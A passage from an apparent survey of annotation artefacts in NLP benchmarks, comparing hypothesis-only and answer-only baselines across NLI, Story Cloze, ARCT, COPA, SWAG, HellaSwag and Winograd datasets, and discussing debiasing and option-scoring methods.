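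### Written, judged and converted datasets

Poliak and colleagues sorted their ten datasets into three groups by how the data was created. For "elicited" datasets, workers wrote hypotheses for a given label. For "judged" datasets, an automatic procedure produced the pairs and people only labelled them. "Recast" datasets were converted automatically from data for other language tasks.

| Dataset | Type | Pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Gain |
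|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 34.7 |
| MNLI (matched, development set) | Elicited | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 20.1 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 6.5 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | 5.4 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| Add-one RTE | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
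| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 21.1 |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 3.6 |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0 |

The elicited datasets have two of the three largest gains, as one would expect if writing the hypotheses produces the cues. But the four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest. On each, the classifier gave every item the most common label, and it may have had too few examples to learn anything better. For MPE there is separate evidence that the cues are weak, since its highest word scores are mostly between 0.5 and 0.67, while SNLI's are above 0.8.

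Hypotheses in DPR repeat almost the whole premise, so a person could usually answer from the hypothesis alone. For example, the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" becomes the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", and the label depends on whether "they" refers to dogs. The 2018 classifier scored at chance, but a model with more background knowledge might score well, and that would not be evidence of an artefact.

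In SPR, for example, the hypotheses state properties of people and things in an event. The hypothesis-only classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". It beat the best published full-input score of the time, 80.6%, largely, it seems, by learning what kinds of things can be aware or act on purpose. Poliak and colleagues class this as background knowledge, not as a give-away.

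In FN+, the signal was bad grammar. Replacing words with supposed paraphrases to build the dataset had produced hypotheses like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read a sample of the classifier's correct answers. In that sample, 88% of the hypotheses labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labelled as not entailed.

They also recommended that every new inference dataset come with a hypothesis-only score, and many now do. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) trained RoBERTa and SciBERT, a BERT for scientific text, with and without the premises. Both did much worse without them, and the paper concludes that its dataset has no hypothesis-only artefacts. A drop is not enough to show this, because BERT's score also drops by 18 points on SNLI, which is full of artefacts. Ruling out artefacts requires a hypothesis-only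 score close to the majority baseline.

### Can better instructions remove the cues?

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tested whether changing how annotators write hypotheses changes the cues. They gave professional annotators five sets of instructions and collected 8,500 training pairs with each. One set copied MNLI's procedure. In the other four, annotators read a full paragraph as the premise, started from a copy of the premise and edited it, started from a similar sentence, or wrote a sentence that was true of one premise but not of another.

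All four changes weakened the links between words and labels. Editing the premise weakened them most and largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, probably because an annotator who starts from a full sentence can make it false by changing a word, as when "promote" became "demote". However, models trained first on the data from MNLI's procedure did best on other language tasks afterwards, so the cleaner data wasn't better for that kind of training, at least at this size.

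Nie and colleagues collected hypotheses adversarially. Workers wrote a hypothesis for a given label, saw what a trained model predicted, and kept trying until they fooled it or ran out of attempts. The test sets contain only items that fooled the model and whose labels other people then confirmed. They ran three rounds, each with a stronger model.

| Classifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
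| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on all data including the new set | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Full input, trained on all data including the new set | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

All three are RoBERTa models, and uniform chance is 33.3%. The procedure itself makes low scores likely in the first row, so they are limited evidence of success. The workers wrote against models trained on SNLI and MNLI, and an item with a familiar cue for the right label would rarely have fooled those models. After training on the new data, the hypothesis-only classifier scores well above chance, so the adversarial hypotheses also contain cues. In rounds 2 and 3, adding the premise raised the score by less than three points. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult the tests are, which is reasonable, but it also means that a full-input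 score of 44% in those rounds is very weak evidence of inference.

### The disputed figure for MNLI

Kavumba and colleagues report far higher hypothesis-only scores on MNLI than anyone else. Their RoBERTa-large classifier averaged 90.1% on the matched set and 90.0% on the mismatched set. They compare these results with the 2018 fastText scores and conclude that MNLI has many more cues than people had thought.

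Two other groups trained RoBERTa on MNLI hypotheses. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used the smaller RoBERTa-base in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. Nie and colleagues trained on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI together.

| Study | Model | Input | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | Hypothesis | 53.9% | 52.3% |
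| Poliak and colleagues | Recurrent network | Hypothesis | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | Hypothesis | not given | 60.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | RoBERTa | Hypothesis | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Kavumba and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Hypothesis | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Nie and colleagues | RoBERTa | Premise and hypothesis | 90.8% | 90.6% |

The other two RoBERTa results support a figure of about 60 to 62%, which is moderately better than the 2018 classifiers, as was the case on SNLI. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because each set has nearly 10,000 items and the standard error is about half a point.

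The 90.1% is also almost the same as RoBERTa's score with both sentences, which is 90.2% in the original RoBERTa paper, as Nie and colleagues cite it. If a model could score 90.1% from the hypothesis alone, the premises in MNLI would add practically nothing. Kavumba and colleagues don't explain why their figure is so high, and the cause is unknown. Their SNLI score of 71.9%, from the same procedure, agrees with other studies. Until someone reproduces the MNLI number, 60 to 62% is the better estimate for a masked model. Kavumba and colleagues also used this classifier's correct answers to decide which MNLI items contain cues, so their later comparison of items with and without cues depends on the classifier.

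### When a language model writes the hypotheses

Language models can now write hypotheses for much less money than crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, all left-to-right models from 2023. Each wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions, which came to 133,629 pairs. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% for the human version. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each set, using BERT and Naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts.

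| Who wrote the hypotheses | BERT | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% | 64% |
| Mistral | 86% | 80% |
| Llama-2 | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 92% |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but they were also the easiest to predict from the hypothesis alone. GPT-4 wrote one contradiction per caption, about 44,500 in total, and more than 10,000 of them (over a fifth) contain the phrase "swimming in a pool".

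The models' hypotheses also share patterns with human-written ones. A BERT classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on human ones. The example in the instructions influenced the wording here too, making "sitting" and "couch" cues for contradiction in Mistral's data. These results are for raw output from older models, and newer ones might vary their wording more, particularly if prompted to.

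Filtering and human labelling can reduce artefacts in generated data. For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) picked out MNLI items on which a RoBERTa classifier's predictions had varied during training, and had GPT-3 write new pairs with the same pattern of reasoning. They kept the generated pairs on which the classifier's predictions had varied most, and had two people label each one. Annotators could also revise the text, but Liu and colleagues asked for minimal changes because freer revision could bring artefacts back. The resulting 107,885 pairs have fewer of the known artefacts than MNLI. A hypothesis-only score on this dataset should be compared with the 48% accuracy of always guessing neutral on the test set.

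### Using the hypothesis-only model in training

A hypothesis-only classifier can also help to train a model that relies less on the cues. The best-known method is called product of experts. Researchers first train the hypothesis-only classifier and freeze it. They then train the main model on full pairs, but calculate its loss from the two models' combined prediction, a formula that *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) gives as

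combined = softmax(log p + log b)

where p stands for the main model's label probabilities and b for those of the frozen classifier. At test time they use p alone.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping" and the frozen classifier gives contradiction 90% and the other two labels 5% each. At the start of training, the main model gives each label a third, so the combined prediction is the same as the frozen classifier's. If the right label is contradiction, the loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.11, compared with 1.10 in ordinary training. Learning the cue would barely lower this loss, because the frozen classifier already supplies it. If the right label is entailment, the loss is 3.0, and the main model has to use the premise to lower it.

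A simpler alternative weights each training item by 1 minus the probability that the frozen classifier assigns to the correct label. Liu and colleagues tried weighting and product of experts on BERT-base, using the RoBERTa-base that scored 60.4% on MNLI as the frozen classifier. On "hard" SNLI items, which a hypothesis-only fastText had got wrong, BERT-base scored 72.2% with ordinary training, 72.6% with weighting and 71.8% with product of experts. On MNLI itself the scores were 83.5%, 84.3% and 83.3%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) used a deliberately weak small BERT in place of the hypothesis-only classifier, and product of experts lowered accuracy on the hard MNLI items from 76.7% to 75.6%. These results give little reason to expect large gains on items without cues.

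Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports a better result on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a model pretrained to detect replaced tokens rather than fill in masks. Accuracy was 89.1% with product-of-experts training and 89.3% with ordinary training, while the share of items on which the model agreed with the hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

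The method is a form of weighting, despite the title. Each item's weight is 1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε), divided by the average weight, where confidence is the hypothesis-only classifier's highest label probability and ε is a constant. The formula doesn't depend on whether that label is correct, so it also reduces the weight of items on which the classifier is confidently wrong, even though these best train a model not to rely on the cue. The reported weights don't match the formula. For confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, they differ by a factor of ten, but the formula gives a factor of at most 3.7.

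The paper reports hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7% in the text but 45.8% in its results table. Both are far below the 67 to 72% that others found on SNLI. Assuming all the figures come from the same test set, only the lower one is consistent with the reported agreement rates. If the classifier were right on 57.7% of items, a model that is wrong on 10.9% would have to agree with it on at least 46.8%, but the reported agreement is 45.00%.

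If the classifier's accuracy is 45.8%, a perfect model would agree with it on 45.8% of items, so the fall in agreement to 45.00% is about what one would hope for from a model that had stopped following the cues. But the classifier was weak, and the paper gives a single score for each model without reporting the variation between runs. On 150 test items with negation and high word overlap, the weighted model scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six items.

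## Models fine-tuned on the answer options alone

Researchers get an answer-only baseline for a multiple-choice test by training and testing a classifier on the options alone. Most of the experiments in this section date from 2017 to 2021 and used models much weaker than current ones, so their full-input scores are mainly of historical interest. But the experiments changed how people write and select wrong options.

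### Right and wrong endings to a story

The Story Cloze test gives a four-sentence story and two possible fifth sentences. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, and she tells him to grow up. He then admits he wanted her to like him. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance." The wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected."

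The test was designed to prevent shortcuts. The same crowd worker wrote both endings for a story, so differences between writers couldn't give away the answer, and each ending had to be sensible on its own. None of the designers' own baseline models scored above 59% (chance is 50%).

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a simple linear classifier on the story endings alone. Its features were the length of the ending, sequences of up to five words (with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their part of speech) and sequences of four characters. The classifier scored 72.4%, while the best system of the time scored 74.7% with the story. Adding a neural language model with access to the story raised the classifier's score to only 75.2%.

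When the classifier had to judge each ending separately, it was right only 64.5% of the time. Multiple choice is easier because the classifier only has to rank the right ending above the wrong one, so a weak cue can produce a fairly high score. If the scores of right and wrong endings follow bell curves of equal width, and the two scores in each item are independent, 64.5% on single endings corresponds to about 70% on pairs.

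Schwartz and colleagues found that wrong endings had fewer pronouns, more negative language, such as "hates", and slightly fewer words, averaging 8.47 compared with 8.75 for right endings. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, also found more negation in the wrong endings. The word "pizza" was more common in them too, perhaps because it came to mind quickly when a worker needed a different object. Right endings had a more positive tone. The differences in length and tone were too large to be due to chance, but they were of little use for prediction. A classifier that used only length, tone and sentence complexity scored 50.3%, while one that used word sequences scored 69.7%.

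Sharma and colleagues then built a new version of the test from new five-sentence stories, trying two ways of getting a wrong ending. Some workers wrote both endings, as before, but had to keep them similar in length and tone. Others edited the story's real last sentence until the story stopped making sense, without simply adding "not". An endings-only classifier scored 70.9% on the first set and 69.5% on the edited one, so editing helped only slightly. The team chose the editing method and kept only stories on which three further workers agreed about both endings.

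| System | Original test | Rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, endings only | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Best earlier system, with the story | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| BERT-based system, endings only | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| BERT-based system, with the story | 90.1% | 82.0% |

On the rebuilt test, the best earlier system scored lower with the story than the linear classifier did without it. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had relied on the old cues. Given only the endings, the later BERT-based system scored well above the linear classifier, so the rebuilt test's endings also contain information about the answer that word and character counts don't capture.

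Including the story raised BERT's score by 9.5 points on the original test and about 13 on the rebuilt one, mostly because of the story's last sentence. Leaving out only that sentence lowered the score on the original test to 83.6%, while leaving out any one of the other three lowered it by at most half a point. Sharma and colleagues recommended reporting scores on both versions, because a high score on the original alone is weak evidence of story understanding.

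### Arguments and the word "not"

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

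In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large on this task 20 times. The best run with the full input scored 77.0%, close to the 79.8% average of people without training. The best run with only the warrants scored 71.2%. The medians were closer together, at 71.2% with the full input and 67.5% with the warrants alone.

The strongest single-word cue was "not". Niven and Kao describe such a cue with two numbers. Its coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in only one of the two options, and its productivity is the share of those items in which that option is correct. A model that follows the cue wherever it applies and guesses elsewhere would have an accuracy of

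coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × 0.5

Across the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, so a rule that picks the warrant containing "not", and guesses when the word doesn't distinguish the two warrants, would be 57% accurate. In the test set, the productivity of "not" is only 52%, and the same rule would be about 51.5% accurate. BERT's 71.2% accuracy on warrants alone must therefore come largely from other cues or combinations of words. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did and had learned when to ignore it.

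"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" argues that cues explain all of BERT's performance on the full task, where its best score was 77%. With the warrants alone, BERT's best score was 71%. It rose by about four points when the reason was added and by two when the claim was added instead, and the three figures sum to 77%. But gains from separately trained models needn't add up, and these are the best of 20 runs. The median fell to 57.4% with the reason and 50.3% with the claim.

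The balanced test is much better evidence. It adds a copy of every item with the claim negated and the other warrant marked correct. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so a model that sees only the warrants must score 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, had a median score of 50.5% on the balanced test and a best score of 53.3%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is a fair description of the models they trained on data in which the cues predicted the answer. Models trained on the balanced data scored above chance, which Niven and Kao attribute to patterns linking claims and warrants. They recommend the balanced set as the standard for future work, and later papers cite the original set as an example of how a cue can inflate a score.

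### COPA's easy and hard items

COPA is smaller and its cues are weaker. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), RoBERTa-large scored 87.7% with the full input. A RoBERTa trained only on the alternatives averaged 59.6%, which is more than four standard errors above chance on 500 items.

The paper attributes the result to words that are more common in correct or incorrect alternatives. For example, in 106 of the 500 training items, the word "a" appears in only one of the alternatives, and that alternative is correct 57.5% of the time. With so few items, this difference could easily be luck, and the differences for the other listed words could almost as easily be. The 59.6% score is on new items, so the alternatives do contain some signal, but part of the score may reflect background knowledge about which events are more likely.

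The researchers then used the answer-only model to split the test set. The 190 items it answered correctly in all three training runs became the "easy" set, and the other 310 became the "hard" set. Some easy items are there by luck, because three independent random guesses would all be correct on about 62 of the 500 items.

They also wrote a mirrored copy of every training item, with the same alternatives but a new premise that makes the other alternative correct. If the original premise is that a stain came out of a shirt, the correct cause is "I bleached the shirt" rather than "I patched the shirt". The mirrored premise is that the shirt no longer has a hole, so "I patched the shirt" is correct. Adding these copies gives Balanced COPA, which has 1,000 training items and the same test set as before.

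| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Original | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT-large | Half of Balanced COPA | 76.8% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | Original | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | Half of Balanced COPA | 87.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

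With the original training data, BERT scored 12 points higher on easy items than on hard ones. Training on Balanced COPA removed the gap and lowered its overall score by only two points, so BERT could use more than the cues. However, the gain on hard items could come from having twice as much data. When trained on half of Balanced COPA, which is the same size as the original set, BERT improved by less than a point on hard items and RoBERTa barely changed.

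A system can score higher on easy items than on hard ones without having learned cues from the training data. An older system that never trained on COPA, and used only how often words occur together in a large body of text, scored 75.3% on easy items and 69.0% on hard ones. RoBERTa's gap is the same size, which supports the paper's conclusion that RoBERTa depends less on the cues than BERT does.

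Kavumba and colleagues reused the split in 2022, after COPA had become part of SuperGLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. They trained RoBERTa-large to answer by filling in a blank. With eight training examples, it scored 79.1% on easy items and 77.4% on hard ones, and with 100 it scored 84.6% and 80.0%. They conclude that the model starts to use the cues as the training set grows. The 4.6-point gap is too small to establish this with so few test items, though it fits the idea that a model needs enough examples to learn a cue.

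### Adversarial filtering in SWAG and HellaSwag

The human-written wrong options in Story Cloze contained cues, so Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used a language model to write the wrong options in *SWAG*. Each of SWAG's 113,000 items starts from two consecutive video captions. The model being tested receives the first caption and the opening of the second, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and chooses among four endings. The correct ending is usually the rest of the real caption, in this case "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

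Machine-written endings have their own give-away patterns, which Zellers and colleagues tried to remove by adversarial filtering:

1. A language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each item, and nine of them go into a working set.
2. The researchers split the items at random and train a discriminator on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. They run the discriminator on the other 20% and look for "easy" wrong endings, which score lower than the real one.
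4. They replace up to two easy endings per item with unused candidates that the discriminator scores higher.
5. They make a new random split, train the discriminator again and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.

Suppose the discriminator gives the real ending 0.8 and a generated one 0.3. The generated ending is easy to detect, and an unused candidate that scores 0.6 can replace it. The new ending still scores below the real one, so finding one that scores higher may take several rounds. Each round uses a new split to test the discriminator on items it hasn't seen, so the procedure targets patterns that carry over between items.

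In SWAG, the discriminator combined four small models that used features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings and removed wrong endings that were gibberish or better than the real one.

Simple classifiers did poorly when given only the remaining endings; fastText, for example, scored 26.9%. But a recurrent network that used ELMo, a pretrained language model from 2018, scored 42.9% on the endings alone and 50.6% with the context. The best model in the SWAG paper scored 59.2% with the context.

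BERT-large scored 86.7% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) retrained the model without the context, and it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, so much of the signal was in the choice of words.

Part of that signal may be background knowledge rather than recognition of a language model's style. The SWAG researchers asked crowd workers why the right ending was better than a wrong one that their best model had chosen. In about a third of the answers, the wrong ending was implausible in any context or badly formed, so a reader could reject it without seeing the first caption.

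The filter missed these cues partly because it could remove only patterns that its discriminator detected, and the four small models in that discriminator had learned much less about language than BERT. The language model that wrote the endings was also too weak. When Zellers and colleagues filtered its endings again, with BERT-large as the discriminator, accuracy never fell below about 75%. BERT must have classified nearly all the candidates as machine-written, so the filter had few harder endings to swap in. With endings from GPT, a stronger left-to-right model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

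HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-large to filter them. Its contexts come from video captions and from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The WikiHow endings are two sentences long because longer texts gave GPT more chances to make mistakes that people would notice, but three-sentence endings were also easier for BERT. Crowd workers then replaced wrong endings that seemed realistic.

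People scored 95.6% on the 2019 test set, and fine-tuned BERT-large scored 47.3% with the context. BERT's score is strong evidence that the SWAG cues no longer worked, but weaker evidence about its common sense, because the filter had selected wrong endings that were hard for BERT to classify. A BERT discriminator set up as for SWAG also takes the context as input, so the filter could remove endings that BERT had correctly rejected because they did not fit the context.

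Filtering against one model also doesn't guarantee that a stronger one will find no cues to the answer. When Zellers and colleagues filtered WikiHow endings with the smaller BERT-base, BERT-large scored 63% on the filtered set. HellaSwag replaced SWAG as the harder version of the task, and later models have far exceeded BERT's score on it. HellaSwag was still in use in 2025, when Chizhov and colleagues examined its flaws and proposed a filtered version, GoldenSwag.

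### Winograd sentences and their twins

In a Winograd sentence, the model has to decide which of two things a pronoun refers to. A well-known pair reads:

- "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large."
- "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too small."

The answer is the trophy in one sentence of the pair and the suitcase in the other. A model given only the words "trophy" and "suitcase" would have to give the same answer to both, so it would get exactly one right. Any cues must be in what remains of the sentence.

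*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cuts the sentences in two ways. For "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", the first way removes both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the second keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". In both cases the model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. A model can make such choices from word associations in some sentences, for example when the options are a racecar and a school bus and the remaining text is about going fast.

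They also proposed counting a pair as correct only if the model gets both twins right. This lowers the score for independent guessing from 50% to 25%, and a model no longer gets credit for using a cue that works for only one twin. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on full sentences from WinoGrande, the large crowdsourced collection, and tested it on WinoGrande and on the original expert-written Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC).

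| Test | Input | Single sentences | Both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| WSC | Candidates removed | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| WSC | Pronoun part only | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande | Full sentence | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande | Candidates removed | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande | Pronoun part only | 53.1% | 22.3% |

The WSC results are clearly above chance, while the WinoGrande results are close to it. WinoGrande's creators used an algorithm to filter out items with statistical cues, which may explain the difference. But RoBERTa was trained on full sentences, so the low scores don't rule out cues that a model trained on cut sentences could learn. Some of the WSC accuracy may also come from memorization. RoBERTa got both trophy sentences right under both treatments, and Elazar and colleagues found signs that its training text included this famous example.

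Masked models can be tested without fine-tuning by replacing the pronoun with the correct noun and hiding the word that differs between the twin sentences. The model fills in "the trophy is too ___" and "the brown suitcase is too ___", choosing between "large" and "small" each time. On WSC, RoBERTa-large scored 73.9% on single sentences and 47.8% on pairs, while ALBERT-xxlarge scored 78.8% and 57.6%. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large scored 54.9% and 12.5%, and ALBERT-xxlarge scored 58.7% and 20.8%.

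Elazar and colleagues describe the WinoGrande results as random performance, but random guessing would produce a different pattern. The two scores also determine how often a model gets both twins wrong:

both wrong = 1 + both right − 2 × single-sentence accuracy

On WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large got both twins right in 12.5% of pairs and both wrong in about 3% (1 + 0.125 − 2 × 0.549). It therefore got exactly one right in about 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. In this format, getting exactly one right means choosing the same word for both twins, so changing the noun before the blank rarely changed RoBERTa's answer.

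Elazar and colleagues recommended using WinoGrande to evaluate models but not to train them, because a model trained on a large set can learn the commonsense facts that the test is meant to measure. WinoGrande's validation set was still in use in 2025, when *WinoWhat* examined it. WSC is harder to use for evaluating current models, because its sentences have been public for years and GPT-3's training text included some of them.

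## Scoring answer options without fine-tuning

A language model can take a multiple-choice test without fine-tuning by scoring how probable each option is as text. Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, it can't learn from labelled items that, for example, negative words tend to appear in wrong endings, so it can beat chance on the options alone only if the correct options tend to be more probable.

On the argument test in which "not" was a cue, fine-tuned BERT fell from a median of 71% to about 50% on the balanced version, where the cues cancel out. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scored 54.3% on the original version and 59.9% on the balanced one in the seven-test commonsense study by Zhou and colleagues. *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (Abramson and Emami, 2022) gives the score on the original version as 60.6%. With either figure, there is no sign that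 RoBERTa-large relied on those cues.

### Two ways to score a text

For a left-to-right model, the log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the whole text W:

log P(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | the tokens before wₜ)

For a masked model, the pseudo-log-likelihood uses the tokens on both sides:

PLL(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens of W)

The formulas for log probability and pseudo-log-likelihood look similar but can give very different results. Salazar and colleagues compared them on the phrase "San Francisco". GPT-2, a left-to-right model, gave "San" a log probability of −7.7 (about 1 in 2,300) and "Francisco" −0.9, for a total of −8.7. RoBERTa gave "San" −0.006, because it could see "Francisco", and "Francisco" −1.0, for a total of about −1.0. The pseudo-log-likelihood measures how well the words of a text fit together and isn't the log of a probability, so a rare phrase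 can get a very good score.

The same thing happens when the model splits a word into several tokens. If "suitcase" becomes "suit" and "case", a masked model given "suit" will easily predict "case". Elazar and colleagues pointed out that this distorts comparisons between options. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf, 2023) corrects for this by hiding the target token together with any later tokens of the same word. The corrected scores agree better with those of left-to-right models. The problem is probably worse in an answer-only baseline, where one long word can make up much of the text.

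Masked scoring is also slow. Scoring a text of n tokens takes n runs of the model, each on the full text, so the computation grows with the square of the length, as *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (2020) notes. Abramson and Emami needed nearly 18 hours on a four-GPU machine to score WinoGrande's large training set with ALBERT-xxlarge, another masked model, and about 4 hours with RoBERTa-large.

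### What to divide by, and which words to count

Every extra token lowers the sum of log probabilities, so an unadjusted sum favours short options. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, but this can change which option scores highest. Suppose a left-to-right model gives the tokens of a short option log probabilities of −4, −2 and −1.5, and those of a longer option −4, −2, −1.5, −1, −1 and −1. The short option has the higher sum (−7.5 against −10.5), but the longer one has the higher average (−1.75 against −2.5).

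The example is typical of left-to-right models, whose predictions improve as the text goes on. Hoffmann and colleagues found that averaging favours longer answers on PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande, although length was unrelated to correctness in their tests. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found in *What the HellaSwag?* that Llama 3.2 1B was right on 72% of HellaSwag items where the correct ending was the longest and on 59% of those where a wrong ending was the longest. Averaging makes more sense with masked models, since Salazar and colleagues found that BERT's token scores were roughly level across a sentence, except at the first and last words.

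There is still no single convention. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) follows a common leaderboard, using the plain sum on WinoGrande and MMLU and dividing the sum by the number of characters on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC.

Researchers also have to decide whether to score the context along with the option. In a left-to-right model, the context comes first, so its tokens add the same amount to every option's sum and can't affect the ranking. A masked model uses the option to help predict the context's tokens, so their scores vary by option and affect the ranking. When Zhou and colleagues scored context and option together, the score of the context word "ripened" could have raised the total for "We ate them" just as the score of "ate" could. Deleting the context removes both the text that helps predict the option and the scores of the context's own words.

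How answers are scored can affect accuracy as much as the context does. With the full input, Hoffmann and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag, depending mostly on the scoring formula. Its answer-only score was 50.4%. An answer-only baseline is therefore useful only if it uses the same formula as the full-input score.

### The missing baseline for masked models

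Masked models did well on full inputs without fine-tuning. On SWAG, where chance is 25%, Zhou and colleagues got 68.3% with BERT-large and 76.1% with RoBERTa-large. GPT-2 medium, a left-to-right model of about the same size, got 59.7%. On the video-caption part of HellaSwag, BERT-large got 39.5%, RoBERTa-large 50.0% and GPT-2 medium 33.8%. ALBERT-xxlarge later reached 55.3%.

None of these scores comes with an answer-only baseline, and none appears to have been published for SWAG, HellaSwag or PIQA using a masked model that hasn't been fine-tuned. This gap matters because BERT-large fine-tuned on SWAG's endings alone scored 74.8%, more than the 68.3% it scored with the contexts but without fine-tuning. The endings therefore contain enough information to produce the lower score, but nobody appears to have measured how much of that information the model can use without fine-tuning.

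The closest evidence comes from Elazar and colleagues, who found that RoBERTa-large beat chance on Winograd sentences with parts removed. When they excluded sentences that crowd workers had judged solvable by word association, the model still scored 58.1% with both candidates removed and 59.9% with only the part containing the pronoun. But this model had been fine-tuned on WinoGrande, so its scores may reflect what it learned there.

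### Six sizes of a left-to-right model

The most systematic answer-only results come from Hoffmann and colleagues, who tested Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and five smaller models of the same design. None of the models was trained on the tests. Each cell gives the answer-only score, then the full-input score, in per cent.

| Parameters | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | Social IQa |
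|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8 / 28.0 | 60.2 / 62.6 | 48.5 / 51.3 | 35.5 / 42.0 |
| 117 million | 29.2 / 33.5 | 62.1 / 65.5 | 50.8 / 52.0 | 36.1 / 43.7 |
| 400 million | 35.6 / 44.1 | 65.9 / 70.9 | 49.9 / 52.2 | 36.0 / 45.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2 / 56.7 | 68.4 / 74.4 | 49.7 / 58.1 | 35.8 / 46.9 |
| 7 billion | 50.4 / 69.5 | 70.0 / 77.4 | 52.4 / 64.6 | 36.9 / 48.1 |
| 280 billion | 57.0 / 79.1 | 73.2 / 80.5 | 50.8 / 71.1 | 36.3 / 50.2 |
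| Uniform chance | 25 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |

On PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do a household task, the full-input score rose by 18 points from the smallest model to the largest and the answer-only score rose by 13, so most of the improvement would have been possible without reading the task. On HellaSwag, the answer-only score more than doubled, but the full-input score rose more, and the difference between them grew from 2 to 22 points. The improvement on WinoGrande is the hardest to explain by the answers alone, since answer-only scores stayed near 50% while full-input scores rose by 20 points.

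All six answer-only scores on Social IQa are slightly above chance. Each exceeds 35.4%, which random guessing would rarely do, so the answer options seem to contain a weak cue. Larger models gain no more from it than small ones.

### Why scale helps on only two of the tests

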